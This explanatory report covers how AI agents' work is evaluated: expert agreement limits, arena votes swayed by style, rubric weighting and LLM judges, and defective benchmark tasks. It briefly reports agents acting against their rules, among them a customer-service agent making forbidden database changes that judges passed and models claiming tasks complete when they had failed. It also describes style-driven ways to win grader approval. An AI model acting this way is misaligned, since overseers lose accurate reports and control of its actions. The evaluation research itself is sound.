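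### Why 71% agreement limits every grader

On OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, two experts gave the same verdict 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. No grader could get near 100%, because the experts disagree with each other, so the grader's 66% is best compared with the experts' 71%.

Suppose there are no ties and, on every comparison, 82.4% of experts would choose one deliverable and 17.6% the other. Two experts picked at random would agree 0.824² + 0.176² = 71% of the time. Even an ideal grader, which always chose the majority's preference, would agree with a random expert only about 82% of the time.

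The best achievable score is lower if disagreement is concentrated in certain comparisons. If experts were unanimous on 42% of the comparisons and split evenly on the rest, they would again agree 71% of the time, but the ideal grader would also score 71%. With two possible verdicts, the best achievable score is therefore between 71% and 82%, depending on how the disagreements are spread. The automated grader's 66% is fairly close to that range, and a coin toss would get 50%.

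A grader can have a serious fault even if the gap in agreement is small. Random errors mostly cancel out over 1,980 comparisons, so the models end up in the right order, but a consistent bias towards one model's style doesn't cancel out, however many comparisons the grader makes. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider their grader a full substitute.

### Accuracy, appearance and imperfect blinding

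The comparisons were not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. An expert who recognised these habits could have guessed which model wrote a deliverable, or at least that a human hadn't written it. The researchers did not measure whether this changed any votes.

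Models also won for different reasons. Among the 2025 models, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 did best on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost comparisons mainly because of formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. A longer prompt, much of it about checking the layout, removed the squares and raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

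The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) notes that Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons when the deliverable was plain text, but 46% for PDFs and 48% for slides. The article suggests that layout sways graders even when the content is no better. This may partly explain the gap, but Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different work.

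The appearance of an agent's output often affects how useful it is. If a stage plan is unreadable, the sound engineer will put the monitors in the wrong place. But a single vote doesn't show whether an expert preferred a plan for its choice of monitors or for its nicer icons, so the experts' written reasons are at least as useful as the win rate.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

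For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The standard is whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

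The evaluation uses an overall judgement because, in early trials, work could satisfy every item on a project's rubric and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The rate gives small and large jobs equal weight. The projects that Manus completed in 2025 were worth only 1.2% of the total value.

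The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept a deliverable. But the agents of 2025 failed nearly all the tasks, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time. High agreement would be much stronger evidence of reliable judgments for today's best agent, whose acceptance rate is 41.3%, because random verdicts at that rate would match only about 52% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex, but thought more experienced evaluators and longer reviews could counter this.

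Evaluators also compared agents with each other, choosing one agent, the other or a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. They chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, so most disagreements were about whether the difference was large enough to pick a winner.

In each of these comparisons, evaluators judge which deliverable is closer to being acceptable and which has higher overall quality. The quality judgment counts only if both agents completed the project. This prevents an attractive deliverable that fails the project from beating a plain one that completes it, as could happen in a single vote on which result is better.

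Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 compare differently on GDPval-AA and the Remote Labor Index. On GDPval-AA, Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead, at 1,866 to 1,830, with overlapping error margins. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many projects as Opus 5.5. The tasks and settings differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but a buyer who saw only the GDPval-AA ratings would think the two models were about equally capable.

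### Arenas where users bring their own tasks

Public arenas avoid the cost of hiring experts by asking users to judge work on their own tasks. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for data science. A user uploads data and a question, two agents each produce a full analysis, and the user votes before seeing the models' names. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first with a rating of 1,858, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,725. This gap implies that users would prefer Opus 5 to Sol about 68% of the time.

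Sun and colleagues also examined which features of an analysis were associated with winning. The analysis that took longer to produce won 69.3% of the time, and the one with more words won 68.3%. But a stronger model might both run longer and reason better, so they added the differences in nine features to the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each feature's effect with the models' strengths and the other eight features held constant.

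In this combined model, figures, tables and running time had the clearest links with winning. For two otherwise evenly matched analyses, an advantage of one standard deviation in the number of figures raised the chance of winning from 50% to about 63%, and the same advantage in tables or running time raised it to about 61%. The number of words no longer had a detectable effect, and neither did the number of pages or tool calls.

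A longer run gives an agent time to try more models and check its results, and users may be rewarding that extra work rather than the wait itself. On the chat site compar:IA, where there was less work to do, slower answers had no detectable advantage in the votes. Users also had limited patience on DSArena. When they stopped an agent whose rival had already finished, 80.6% of the stops came within ten minutes. Users gave "faster" as a reason for only 11.1% of the votes with recorded reasons, compared with 60.9% for "more complete" and 48.5% for "more accurate".

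Users may also vote for answers that only appear well supported. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on models that search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims.

### When votes and correctness disagree

Sun and colleagues had three language models judge 500 of the DSArena comparisons. The models agreed with the users' votes 66% to 67% of the time. Each comparison had only one human vote, so this rate can't be compared with how often two users would agree with each other.

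Some of the disagreement was systematic, though. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the models. In 37 comparisons, all three models rated one report higher for its figures and the other higher for correctness. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these cases, while the three models did so in 68% to 78%. In one survival analysis, the user chose the report with stronger charts, but two of the models chose the other because it dealt properly with cases whose outcome was still unknown and didn't treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

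This suggests that users sometimes choose better charts over better statistics, but it is not conclusive. There were only 37 comparisons, and the models decided which report was more correct, so it is unsurprising that they usually voted for that report.

The choice of judge also changed the leaderboard. Each judge's ranking of the 12 models had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.64 with the users' ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. With only 500 votes spread over 66 possible pairs, chance would produce some of the difference.

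In a more worrying example from *BrowserArena*, users voted on 109 web tasks, and DeepSeek R1 came first among five models, although it was the only one that couldn't process screenshots. In a separate test, Anupam and colleagues gave the models 80 tasks on the BBC's website, where a privacy banner covers part of the page. R1 never detected the banner, yet marked its tasks as complete more often than any other model.

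The votes are weak evidence that voters rewarded the most confident agent. The 109 votes among five models come to only about 11 per pair, too few to be sure that R1 was the favourite. R1 also worked from the text of the page, which it may have been able to read without closing the banner. The votes and the test covered different tasks, so they can't show whether voters approved runs that had failed.

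Anupam and colleagues also had new people judge 25 of the original comparisons. The new judges agreed with each other 57.6% of the time, or 83% excluding ties. They spent an average of 57 seconds on each choice, while GDPval's experts took over an hour. The new judges' majority vote matched the original vote on 63.2% of the tasks, and GPT-4o matched it on 68%. Anupam and colleagues still conclude that human and model judges differ by a sizable gap, but these two figures don't support that conclusion.

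Rankings from votes can also differ because people bring different tasks. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collected more than 11,604 votes on ten models from programmers using a coding assistant. Their ranking differed from those of fixed benchmarks and chat arenas, and the paper suggests that the different tasks could explain this. A company choosing an agent for its reports should therefore give more weight to a few hundred votes from its own managers than to thousands from people who do different work.

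An arena can reduce the influence of style by publishing ratings that hold the number of figures or citations constant, using the same kind of regression as Sun and colleagues. But this also removes credit for a chart that the user needed. A better approach is to ask voters about completion and quality separately, as the Remote Labor Index does, and to show them what the agent did. In Kovuru and Jannu's design, voters see a replay of both runs as well as the results, and three people judge each comparison in a random sample so the arena can measure how often they agree.

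## Grading against written criteria, by people and by models

Unlike a vote between two reports, a rubric can show the streaming company what is wrong with each one and whether it is good enough to send to the board. That works only if the rubric contains the right criteria and graders apply them in much the same way.

### Four choices behind each criterion

Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, classifies the criteria in agent rubrics along four axes: evaluation surface, verification mechanism, scoring semantics and criterion origin. In plainer words, these are what the grader looks at, how the grader reaches a verdict, how the verdict becomes points, and where the criterion came from. Here are three criteria that the company might use for an agent's report on why customers leave:

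| Criterion | Surface | Verification | Scoring | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct monthly cancellation rate | Report | Code compares it with billing records | Mandatory pass or fail | Finance manager |
| Excludes test accounts before calculating anything | Trajectory | LLM judge reads the agent's queries | 3 points or none | A mistake in last year's report |
| Explains the causes clearly enough to act on | Report | Support manager reads it | 0, 2 or 4 points | A model's draft, edited by a manager |

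Benchmarks differ in which part of an agent's work they grade. *MyPCBench* (2026) grades the whole trajectory of an agent operating a computer. An LLM judge takes one criterion at a time and reviews every action and screenshot before giving a verdict. *HEPTABench* (2026), a set of tasks in high-energy physics, grades only the submitted results, so the same rubric works for an agent that uses the supplied tools and for one that writes its own code.

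It helps to decide whether a criterion is a matter of fact or of judgement before choosing a grader for it. *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests research agents, labels each of its 4,014 criteria as objective or subjective. It also records whether the user explicitly asked for what the criterion covers, and whether that is essential or nice to have. The objective or subjective label matters because models grade some criteria better than others. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), a study of physics exams, a model and the instructors agreed more on well-defined skills, such as converting between vector forms, than on criteria that called for interpretation. The instructors also agreed less with one another on the criteria that called for interpretation.

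A single rubric can combine partial-credit and all-or-nothing criteria. *GameRecreationBench* (2026) has agents play a game and then rebuild it. Nearly all of its visual criteria allow partial credit, because a copy can look more or less like the original. Most of the other criteria are all or nothing, because an event in the game either happens correctly or doesn't.

Criteria can come from the client's request, from experts, from a model, or from past work. *FinProBench* (2026) derives its criteria from documents that finance professionals produced in the same role. The rubric therefore reflects what the job requires, though it can also include practices that are no longer needed.

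### When a weighted average passes a fatal error

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, had experts write 2,593 criteria for 101 research requests. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5, with negative weights for faults such as irrelevant material. An LLM judge gives each criterion a value m of 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 otherwise. The score is:

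S = Σ wᵢmᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose the streaming company uses this formula with a pass mark of 70%. An agent's report tells the board that 2% of customers cancel each month, when the billing records show 12%. The rest of the report is good:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct monthly cancellation rate | 5 | No | 0 |
| Ranks the reasons customers gave for leaving | 3 | Yes | 3 |
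| Compares new and long-standing customers | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Recommends three actions, with reasons | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Gives a source for every figure | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Opens with a one-page summary | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Labels every chart | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Contains material unrelated to cancellations | −1 | Yes | −1 |

The positive weights add up to 21 and the report earns 15 points, so it scores 71% and passes. The board would plan next year's budget around a cancellation rate one sixth of the real one. If the first criterion is a gate, the report fails regardless of how it does on the others.

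A heavier weight is a less dependable fix. With a weight of 6, the report scores 15/22, or 68%, and fails. If someone later adds two one-point criteria that the report meets, it scores 17/24, or 71%, and passes again. Someone adding a criterion about page numbers wouldn't expect it to make the cancellation rate matter less.

Sharma and colleagues call criteria with weights of 4 or 5 mandatory, but their formula still averages them with the rest. They point out that a score of 60% could mean either a dangerous gap in the core requirements or a sound report that lacks polish. *MyPCBench* helps somewhat by reporting both the weighted score and a "perfect rate", the share of tasks on which the agent met every criterion. The perfect rate is stricter than the company needs, since a report would fail for an unlabelled chart just as it would for a wrong cancellation rate.

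### UpBench: freelancers grading paid jobs

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 322 simple, fixed-price jobs that clients had paid for on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or pitfall (a fault to avoid). They were told to write criteria that take no more than a minute or two to check, such as a required length of 90 to 120 words, and to avoid ones like "Analysis is thorough and insightful".

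Freelancers then marked the agents' work against each criterion and wrote comments. A job counted as complete only if it passed every critical and important criterion. Agents that failed could read the comments and try again:

| Agent's model | Jobs complete on first attempt | Jobs complete after one round of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
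| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

These models are old, and their agents had no web access. The gains are still interesting because an agent can use comments on each criterion to see what to fix. But Yi and colleagues didn't give the agents a second attempt without comments, so some of the gain may come from trying twice. In their published procedure, the agent also gets the rubric at the start, while a freelancer answering the original advertisement would have had only the client's description.

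The definition of a complete job mentions only critical and important criteria, which is odd because the freelancers' instructions also make avoiding pitfalls a condition of acceptance. Read literally, the definition would count a translation with an invented paragraph as complete if the only criterion against inventions was a pitfall.

The larger limitation is that criteria a grader can check in two minutes leave out much of what clients pay for. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that taste, polish and communication affect whether a real client accepts the work. The Remote Labor Index uses overall judgements for the same reason. UpBench also did not measure how often two freelancers would give the same verdict, so nobody knows how many of its jobs a second grader would have changed from complete to incomplete.

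### How often graders agree on a criterion

Other rubric benchmarks measure agreement between the judge and an expert, often with a statistic called macro F1. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the expert agrees with, and recall is the share of the expert's "met" verdicts that the judge also gives. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all the possible verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and random guessing on evenly split yes-or-no criteria gives about 0.5.

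*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists PaperBench and HealthBench, both from 2025, among the earlier benchmarks with rubrics written by people. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria for medical conversations. Sharma and colleagues cite a macro F1 of 0.709 for HealthBench's model grader. They tested their own three LLM judges on 303 research reports, using nine experts' verdicts as the correct answers.

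*PRBench* (2025) measures how well experts agree with each other, which is a necessary comparison for these figures. Two experts and several LLM judges marked answers to 101 professional tasks. In *Autorubric* (2026), two LLM judges marked research agents' answers to 65 questions about AI, using 931 criteria.

| Study | Graders compared | Verdicts | Macro F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | LLM judges and experts | Met or not | 0.72–0.76 | – |
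| Sharma and colleagues | LLM judges and experts | Met, partly met or not | 0.53–0.57 | – |
| *PRBench* | Two experts | Met or not | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| *PRBench* | GPT-4.1 and the experts | Met or not | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| *Autorubric* | Two LLM judges | Met or not | – | 0.53 |

On professional tasks, a good LLM judge agrees with an expert about as often as another expert does. Even when experts grade the same answer against the same criterion, their agreement is well short of perfect, with a kappa near 0.6. As with GDPval's automated grader, similar agreement rates don't rule out a consistent bias in the judge.

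Judges seem to disagree most on the most demanding criteria. In *Autorubric*, the two judges gave different verdicts on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis and on 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing items. The choice of judge also affected whether the gap between the top two research agents was statistically significant. It was significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219).

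Sharma and colleagues conclude from their figures that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. The evidence that it adds ambiguity is weaker than it looks, because they made their yes-or-no verdicts by counting "partly met" as "not met" in the three-way verdicts, and merging two categories can raise raw agreement but not lower it. Chance alone would also give a macro F1 of about 0.33 with three equally common verdicts and 0.5 with two, a difference nearly as large as the one they found. The evidence that partial credit doesn't help tell reports apart is stronger, because the three research agents ranked in the same order with or without it. *DRBench Pro* (2026) also found higher agreement with yes-or-no verdicts for all three of its judges, and adopted yes-or-no grading.

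Some validation studies show people the judge's verdict first, which produces far higher agreement figures. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read an LLM judge's scores and reasoning on 254 criteria and judged 97.5% of the verdicts reasonable. Finding a score reasonable is a much easier test than independently reaching the same score, because two different scores can both be reasonable. Seeing the verdict first can also lead people to defer to the judge, which may have affected the annotators in the study by Rosset and colleagues.

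Adding more judges doesn't always help. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* compared three LLM judges with expert majorities on 100 pairs of research plans. The best judge matched the experts' overall preference 75.3% of the time, but a majority vote of all three matched it only 69.2% of the time. On individual criteria, the judges nearly always agreed when the experts found a violation, but they also often flagged violations where the experts found none.

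Even a low error rate on each criterion can make it unlikely that a judge gets every criterion right. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) took answers that met every criterion and edited each answer to break exactly one. Two LLM judges identified the broken criterion, and no others, in only 27% and 34% of cases. The test is strict because one wrong verdict on any criterion counts as a miss.

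### Rubrics that a model writes

Experts spent more than 2,800 hours on the *ResearchRubrics* benchmark. A model can write a rubric in seconds. The simplest method is to give it the task and ask for criteria, but Qian and colleagues found that on three of six test sets, a judge chose less accurately with rubrics written this way than with no rubric.

Their own method, ARTS-Hybrid, builds the rubric step by step. For the streaming company's report, it would work roughly like this:

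1. Start with the broad heading "overall quality" and have a model propose narrower headings, such as accuracy, causes and recommendations.
2. Take the most important heading that is still too broad to grade and generate several possible sets of criteria for it.
3. Discard any set with criteria that are unclear, irrelevant or redundant, or that together fail to cover the heading.
4. Have two LLM judges apply the remaining sets to six sample reports, ranging from weak to strong. Prefer criteria that separate the reports, on which the judges agree, and that don't all produce the same pattern of scores.
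5. Repeat until every item is specific enough to grade, then check the whole rubric for gaps and overlaps and weight each criterion from 1 to 5.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. When Qian and colleagues chose criteria only by how they performed on sample answers, 17.8% of their choices failed the check for meaning. A criterion can separate good reports from bad ones by coincidence. For example, if the better sample reports all happened to have a table on page one, "has a table on page one" would look like an excellent criterion.

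They then tested how often a judge using each kind of rubric picked the preferred answer from a pair:

| Test set | No rubric | Rubric from a single prompt | ARTS-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 63.1% | 58.6% | 64.3% |
| RM-Bench Chat | 61.2% | 60.5% | 64.3% |
| RewardBench Chat | 87.2% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| RewardBench Chat-Hard | 58.1% | 64.5% | 68.2% |
| RewardBench 2 Precise-IF | 52.9% | 56.3% | 55.6% |
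| RewardBench 2 Focus | 79.8% | 80.3% | 85.6% |

The gain over using no rubric averages about four points and ranges from one to ten. That improvement matters for a judge grading thousands of answers, but the judge still picks the wrong answer about a third of the time or more on four of the six sets. The pairs were answers to single requests, so the results may not carry over to long trajectories.

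Changing how the criteria were weighted made almost no difference to accuracy, which stayed within two points across four ways of combining the same verdicts. For ordinary comparisons, evaluators should therefore spend their time on the criteria rather than the weights. The experiment didn't test gates.

Zhang and colleagues measured how far models' rubrics fall short of people's. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had experts write 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Model judges that wrote their own criteria chose the better answer about 58% of the time at best. Accuracy was 27 percentage points higher when they used the experts' criteria, so the judges were much better at applying a good rubric than at writing one.

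A rubric written by a model may be more useful to the agent than to the grader. In *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving*, Deng (2026) had a model write criteria before a research agent began, then used them to guide the work and revise the report. Scores rose by an average of two to three points on one benchmark and by 16.8 points on a 20-task sample of another.

### Vague, missing and overlapping criteria

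*DRACO* (2026), which trains agents with rubrics, warns against criteria such as "must be thorough". It suggests naming the behaviour instead, such as checking every page of results until one comes back empty. It also advises against joining two requirements with "and", since an agent may meet only one of them.

When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their criteria, macro F1 between judges and experts rose by one to three points. When they had a model expand and rephrase the criteria, macro F1 fell by about 20 points. They suspect that the extra wording shifted the meaning and emphasis. A manager who asks a model to "make this rubric clearer" could easily cause a similar drop.

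Clearer wording can also make judges agree more with each other without making them more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, looked for the clauses in existing grading guidelines that five LLM judges disagreed on most, and had a model rewrite only those. On a set of news summaries, alpha among the judges rose from 0.58 to about 0.65, while rewriting an equal number of other clauses produced no such gain. The judges' agreement with human experts did not improve, however. On two other datasets, one medical and one of casual conversation, neither kind of agreement rose enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

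Missing criteria are harder to notice because graders can agree perfectly on everything the rubric contains. They are often requirements too obvious for the user to state. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs places to rest even if the request doesn't mention them. Models often overlook such requirements when they write rubrics. In Qian and colleagues' tests, rubrics from a single prompt covered 42% to 52% of the experts' criteria, depending on which model judged the match. Building the rubric as a tree raised this only to 44% to 57%.

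When criteria overlap, a report can lose points for the same mistake more than once. Suppose the streaming company's rubric gives 5 points for the correct cancellation rate and also deducts 5 for a wrong one. A report with the wrong rate then loses ten points in total, and the report in the earlier example would fall from 71% to 48%. The company might intend this, because a wrong figure misleads the board more than a missing one. If it doesn't, the penalty is twice as large as it meant it to be.

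*GameRecreationBench* avoids this by charging each fault to a single criterion. *FrontierVideo* (2026), which grades agents that produce videos, has a rule for required elements that are missing entirely. It gives zero on every criterion that depends on the missing element and keeps the total number of points the same. Otherwise an agent could improve its average by leaving out the difficult parts. Both rules are sensible, since a report should lose points only once for a wrong date but should lose all the points for the contents of a missing chapter.

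### What sways the judge

Judges can prefer a long, well-formatted and confident answer even when it does less of what the user asked. Zhang and colleagues included pairs in which the worse answer was better formatted, more confident in tone or at least one and a half times as long. Without a rubric, most of the judges they tested were right on 40% to 50% of these pairs, no better than chance. The researchers chose the pairs to be misleading, so the figures measure this weakness rather than the judges' usual accuracy.

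Rubrics reduce this problem but don't remove it. For two of the agents that Sharma and colleagues tested, report length had a correlation of 0.24 to 0.28 with the rubric score. A longer report can satisfy more criteria, and much of the added information may be useful. But an agent can also collect points by mentioning everything, and a rubric with few penalties for irrelevance does little to discourage this.

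*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises two further biases. When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its choice, and judges tend to favour text that they wrote or that resembles their own. Scoring each answer separately against a rubric removes the effect of order but not the second bias, so a company comparing agents built on Claude and GPT should avoid using either as the only judge.

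Human graders also have biases, such as the halo effect, in which a good overall impression can raise marks on unrelated criteria. In *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared literature surveys separately on outline, content and references. Their choices on content matched those on outline 69.4% of the time, but those on references only 55.6% of the time. *SurveyLens* suggests that headings and section titles influenced the experts' view of the content. Another possible explanation is that a writer who understands a field produces both a better outline and better content.

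A judge can also be consistently wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested LLM judges on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. One judge almost always gave the same verdict when it graded an episode again, but it agreed with the benchmark's check of the final records in only 56.2% of episodes. In 11 episodes, the agent changed the database in a way the rules forbade. The judge passed at least ten of these episodes even when it had the policy document, and a stronger judge passed six. A simple rule that compared expected changes with actual ones caught all 11. Eleven cases are too few to estimate how often judges miss such changes.

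### Rubric scores against overall judgements

People often recommend rubrics because they make grading more consistent. The most direct comparison of rubrics with overall judgements is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 produced three versions of the work for each task, with prompts designed to make them differ in quality. Practising attorneys from one pool then gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 choices between two versions.

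The attorneys' choices matched the intended order far better than their rubric scores did. Averaged across tasks, the correlation between their combined ranking and the intended one was 0.908 for the choices and 0.150 for the rubric scores, where 1 is an exact match. The choices also took less than half as long, and LLM graders showed the same pattern.

A single attorney's judgement was much less accurate than the combined rankings. An attorney choosing between two versions picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time, and that version got the higher score in 54.2% of single pairs of rubric scores. Guessing would give 50%. The combined rankings were more accurate because each task had about 51 choices, or roughly 17 for each pair of versions. If 17 independent votes each have a 67% chance of being right, the majority is right about 93% of the time, but a firm that asks one partner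 to choose between two memos shouldn't expect that accuracy.

The study tests only these rubrics, which the legal technology company Harvey compiled in 2024, before these versions existed. If the prompts mainly changed a memo's organisation and judgement while the rubric mainly counted legal points, the attorneys would have missed the difference however carefully they applied the rubric. The result is still a fair warning, because evaluators regularly apply old rubrics to new models.

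It also measures whether graders found the intended order, not whether they agreed with one another. Yang and colleagues note that earlier research found high agreement with both methods. In a small test by Han and Kim, presenting a guideline as a list of separate criteria slightly lowered agreement among LLM judges on two datasets, from 0.58 to 0.56 on news summaries and from 0.38 to 0.36 on medical answers. Both versions were rubrics, so the test doesn't compare a rubric with an overall impression, but it doesn't support the idea that a longer checklist automatically makes grading more consistent.

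The apparent conflict between these results and those of Zhang and colleagues, whose judges improved so much with expert criteria, probably comes from how the graders used the rubrics. Yang and colleagues' attorneys scored each piece of work against a fixed list, while the judges in *RubricBench* chose between two answers using criteria written for each request. The streaming company could combine these approaches by having its managers compare two reports side by side and consult the criteria as they choose between them.

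## Tracing a failure to the task, the grader or one step of the agent

When an agent fails a cancellation task, the streaming company wants to know what to fix. The agent may not be at fault. Perhaps the instruction was unclear, the cancellation tool was down, or the check rejected a valid result. Even then, an engineer who searches the trajectory for a mistake by the agent will usually find one, because successful runs contain mistakes too.

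### Did the agent fail at all?

Hu, Shukla and Huang (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, separate the errors of coding agents from defects in the tasks. The defects include ambiguous specifications, flaky tests (which can give different verdicts on the same code) and broken environments. Each has an equivalent in the cancellation tests:

| Cause | Example | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous specification | The instruction says "cancel now", but the check expects service to end with the paid month | Ask two managers separately what the instruction requires |
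| Flaky test | The check sometimes reads the database before the new status appears | Grade the same run several times |
| Broken environment | The test system's cancellation tool returns an error for every customer | Have a person try the task in the same system |
| Agent error | The agent cancels another customer's subscription | Rule out the other causes, then read the trajectory |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a similar control. The evaluator tests the same piece of work again, changing only the environment or the testing software, to see whether it still fails. If the same cancellation fails on one copy of the test system and passes on another, the agent probably didn't cause the failure.

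People can make this distinction quite reliably. Annotators in the study by Hu and colleagues agreed with a kappa of 0.929 on a software engineering benchmark. Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa above 0.84 for 158 annotations across two benchmarks. The share of defective tasks differed considerably between those two benchmarks.

Hu and colleagues also built AutoTriage, a language-model judge that investigates failures by running code and tests. They tried three models, each with the text alone, with read-only access to the files, and with a full sandbox. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox, had a kappa of 0.833, about 90% of the human kappa. Running code did not help every model equally.

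The weaker models attributed failures to the task too often and produced plausible defences of the agent. This bias inflates the agent's success rate, because evaluators usually drop defective tasks from the score. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks and five of its 30 failures are due to defective tasks. Its success rate on the valid tasks is 70 out of 95, or 74%. If the judge attributes 15 failures to defective tasks, the rate becomes 70 out of 85, or 82%.

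Noticing that a task is defective is also easier than identifying the defect. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tested models on defects that benchmark authors had already acknowledged. A GPT-5.4 agent found 35% to 60% of them when it had to name the right cause. Counting every flagged task as a success, whatever the reason for the flag, overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points.

### What audits of coding benchmarks found

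SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in METR's maintainer study, was supposed to be free of such defects, because three experts had screened each problem before its release in 2024. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

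- 35.5% had narrow tests, which insist on one particular way of writing the solution.
- 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the description never mentions.
- 5.1% had other problems.

In one problem from the Python tool pylint, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails before any test has run. In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three bugs and the tests cover all of them, but the description covers only one.

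The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model kept failing, where defects are most likely. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. This explains most of the apparent conflict with METR, whose maintainers found that tests had wrongly rejected patches for only one of 27 issues. METR also looked at whether tests had rejected good patches, rather than whether they could. A test that could reject good work may still have rejected a bad patch this time, so finding a defect in the task doesn't show that the agent's work was correct.

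A defect in a task can also make a success suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 to be broken. They did not review the other 445 tasks, so the true number could be higher.

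A revised version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), shows why it helps to examine failed runs as well as the tasks. A language model first compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference solution. Four agent setups then attempted every task, and a judge attributed each failure to the agent or the task. This second check flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed. In one of them, two agents followed the instruction to use a folder's name and reported "Sample.app". The test required "Sample" because the reference solution removed the ".app" ending, which the instruction didn't mention.

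Graders also pass bad work, and people rarely investigate a run that passed. *Veritas* (2026) looked for such errors by submitting deliberately wrong or altered work to official graders. In 36 of 106 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the reference solution still got full marks with one block of its changes removed. In MCP-Atlas, which uses an LLM judge, the judge gave different verdicts on identical input for 72 of 500 tasks. Overall, *Veritas* found more graders that were too lenient than too strict.

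How much defects in tasks matter depends on how the scores are used. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking of 19 agents almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.958. A buyer who only wants the best agent could therefore have used the defective version, but a buyer who needs an agent that succeeds on at least 80% of tasks could have rejected one that does.

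### The decisive error

Once the company has ruled out the task and the grader, it can look for the step that went wrong. If the system divides the job among several agents with different roles, as many do, the company also wants to know which agent was responsible.

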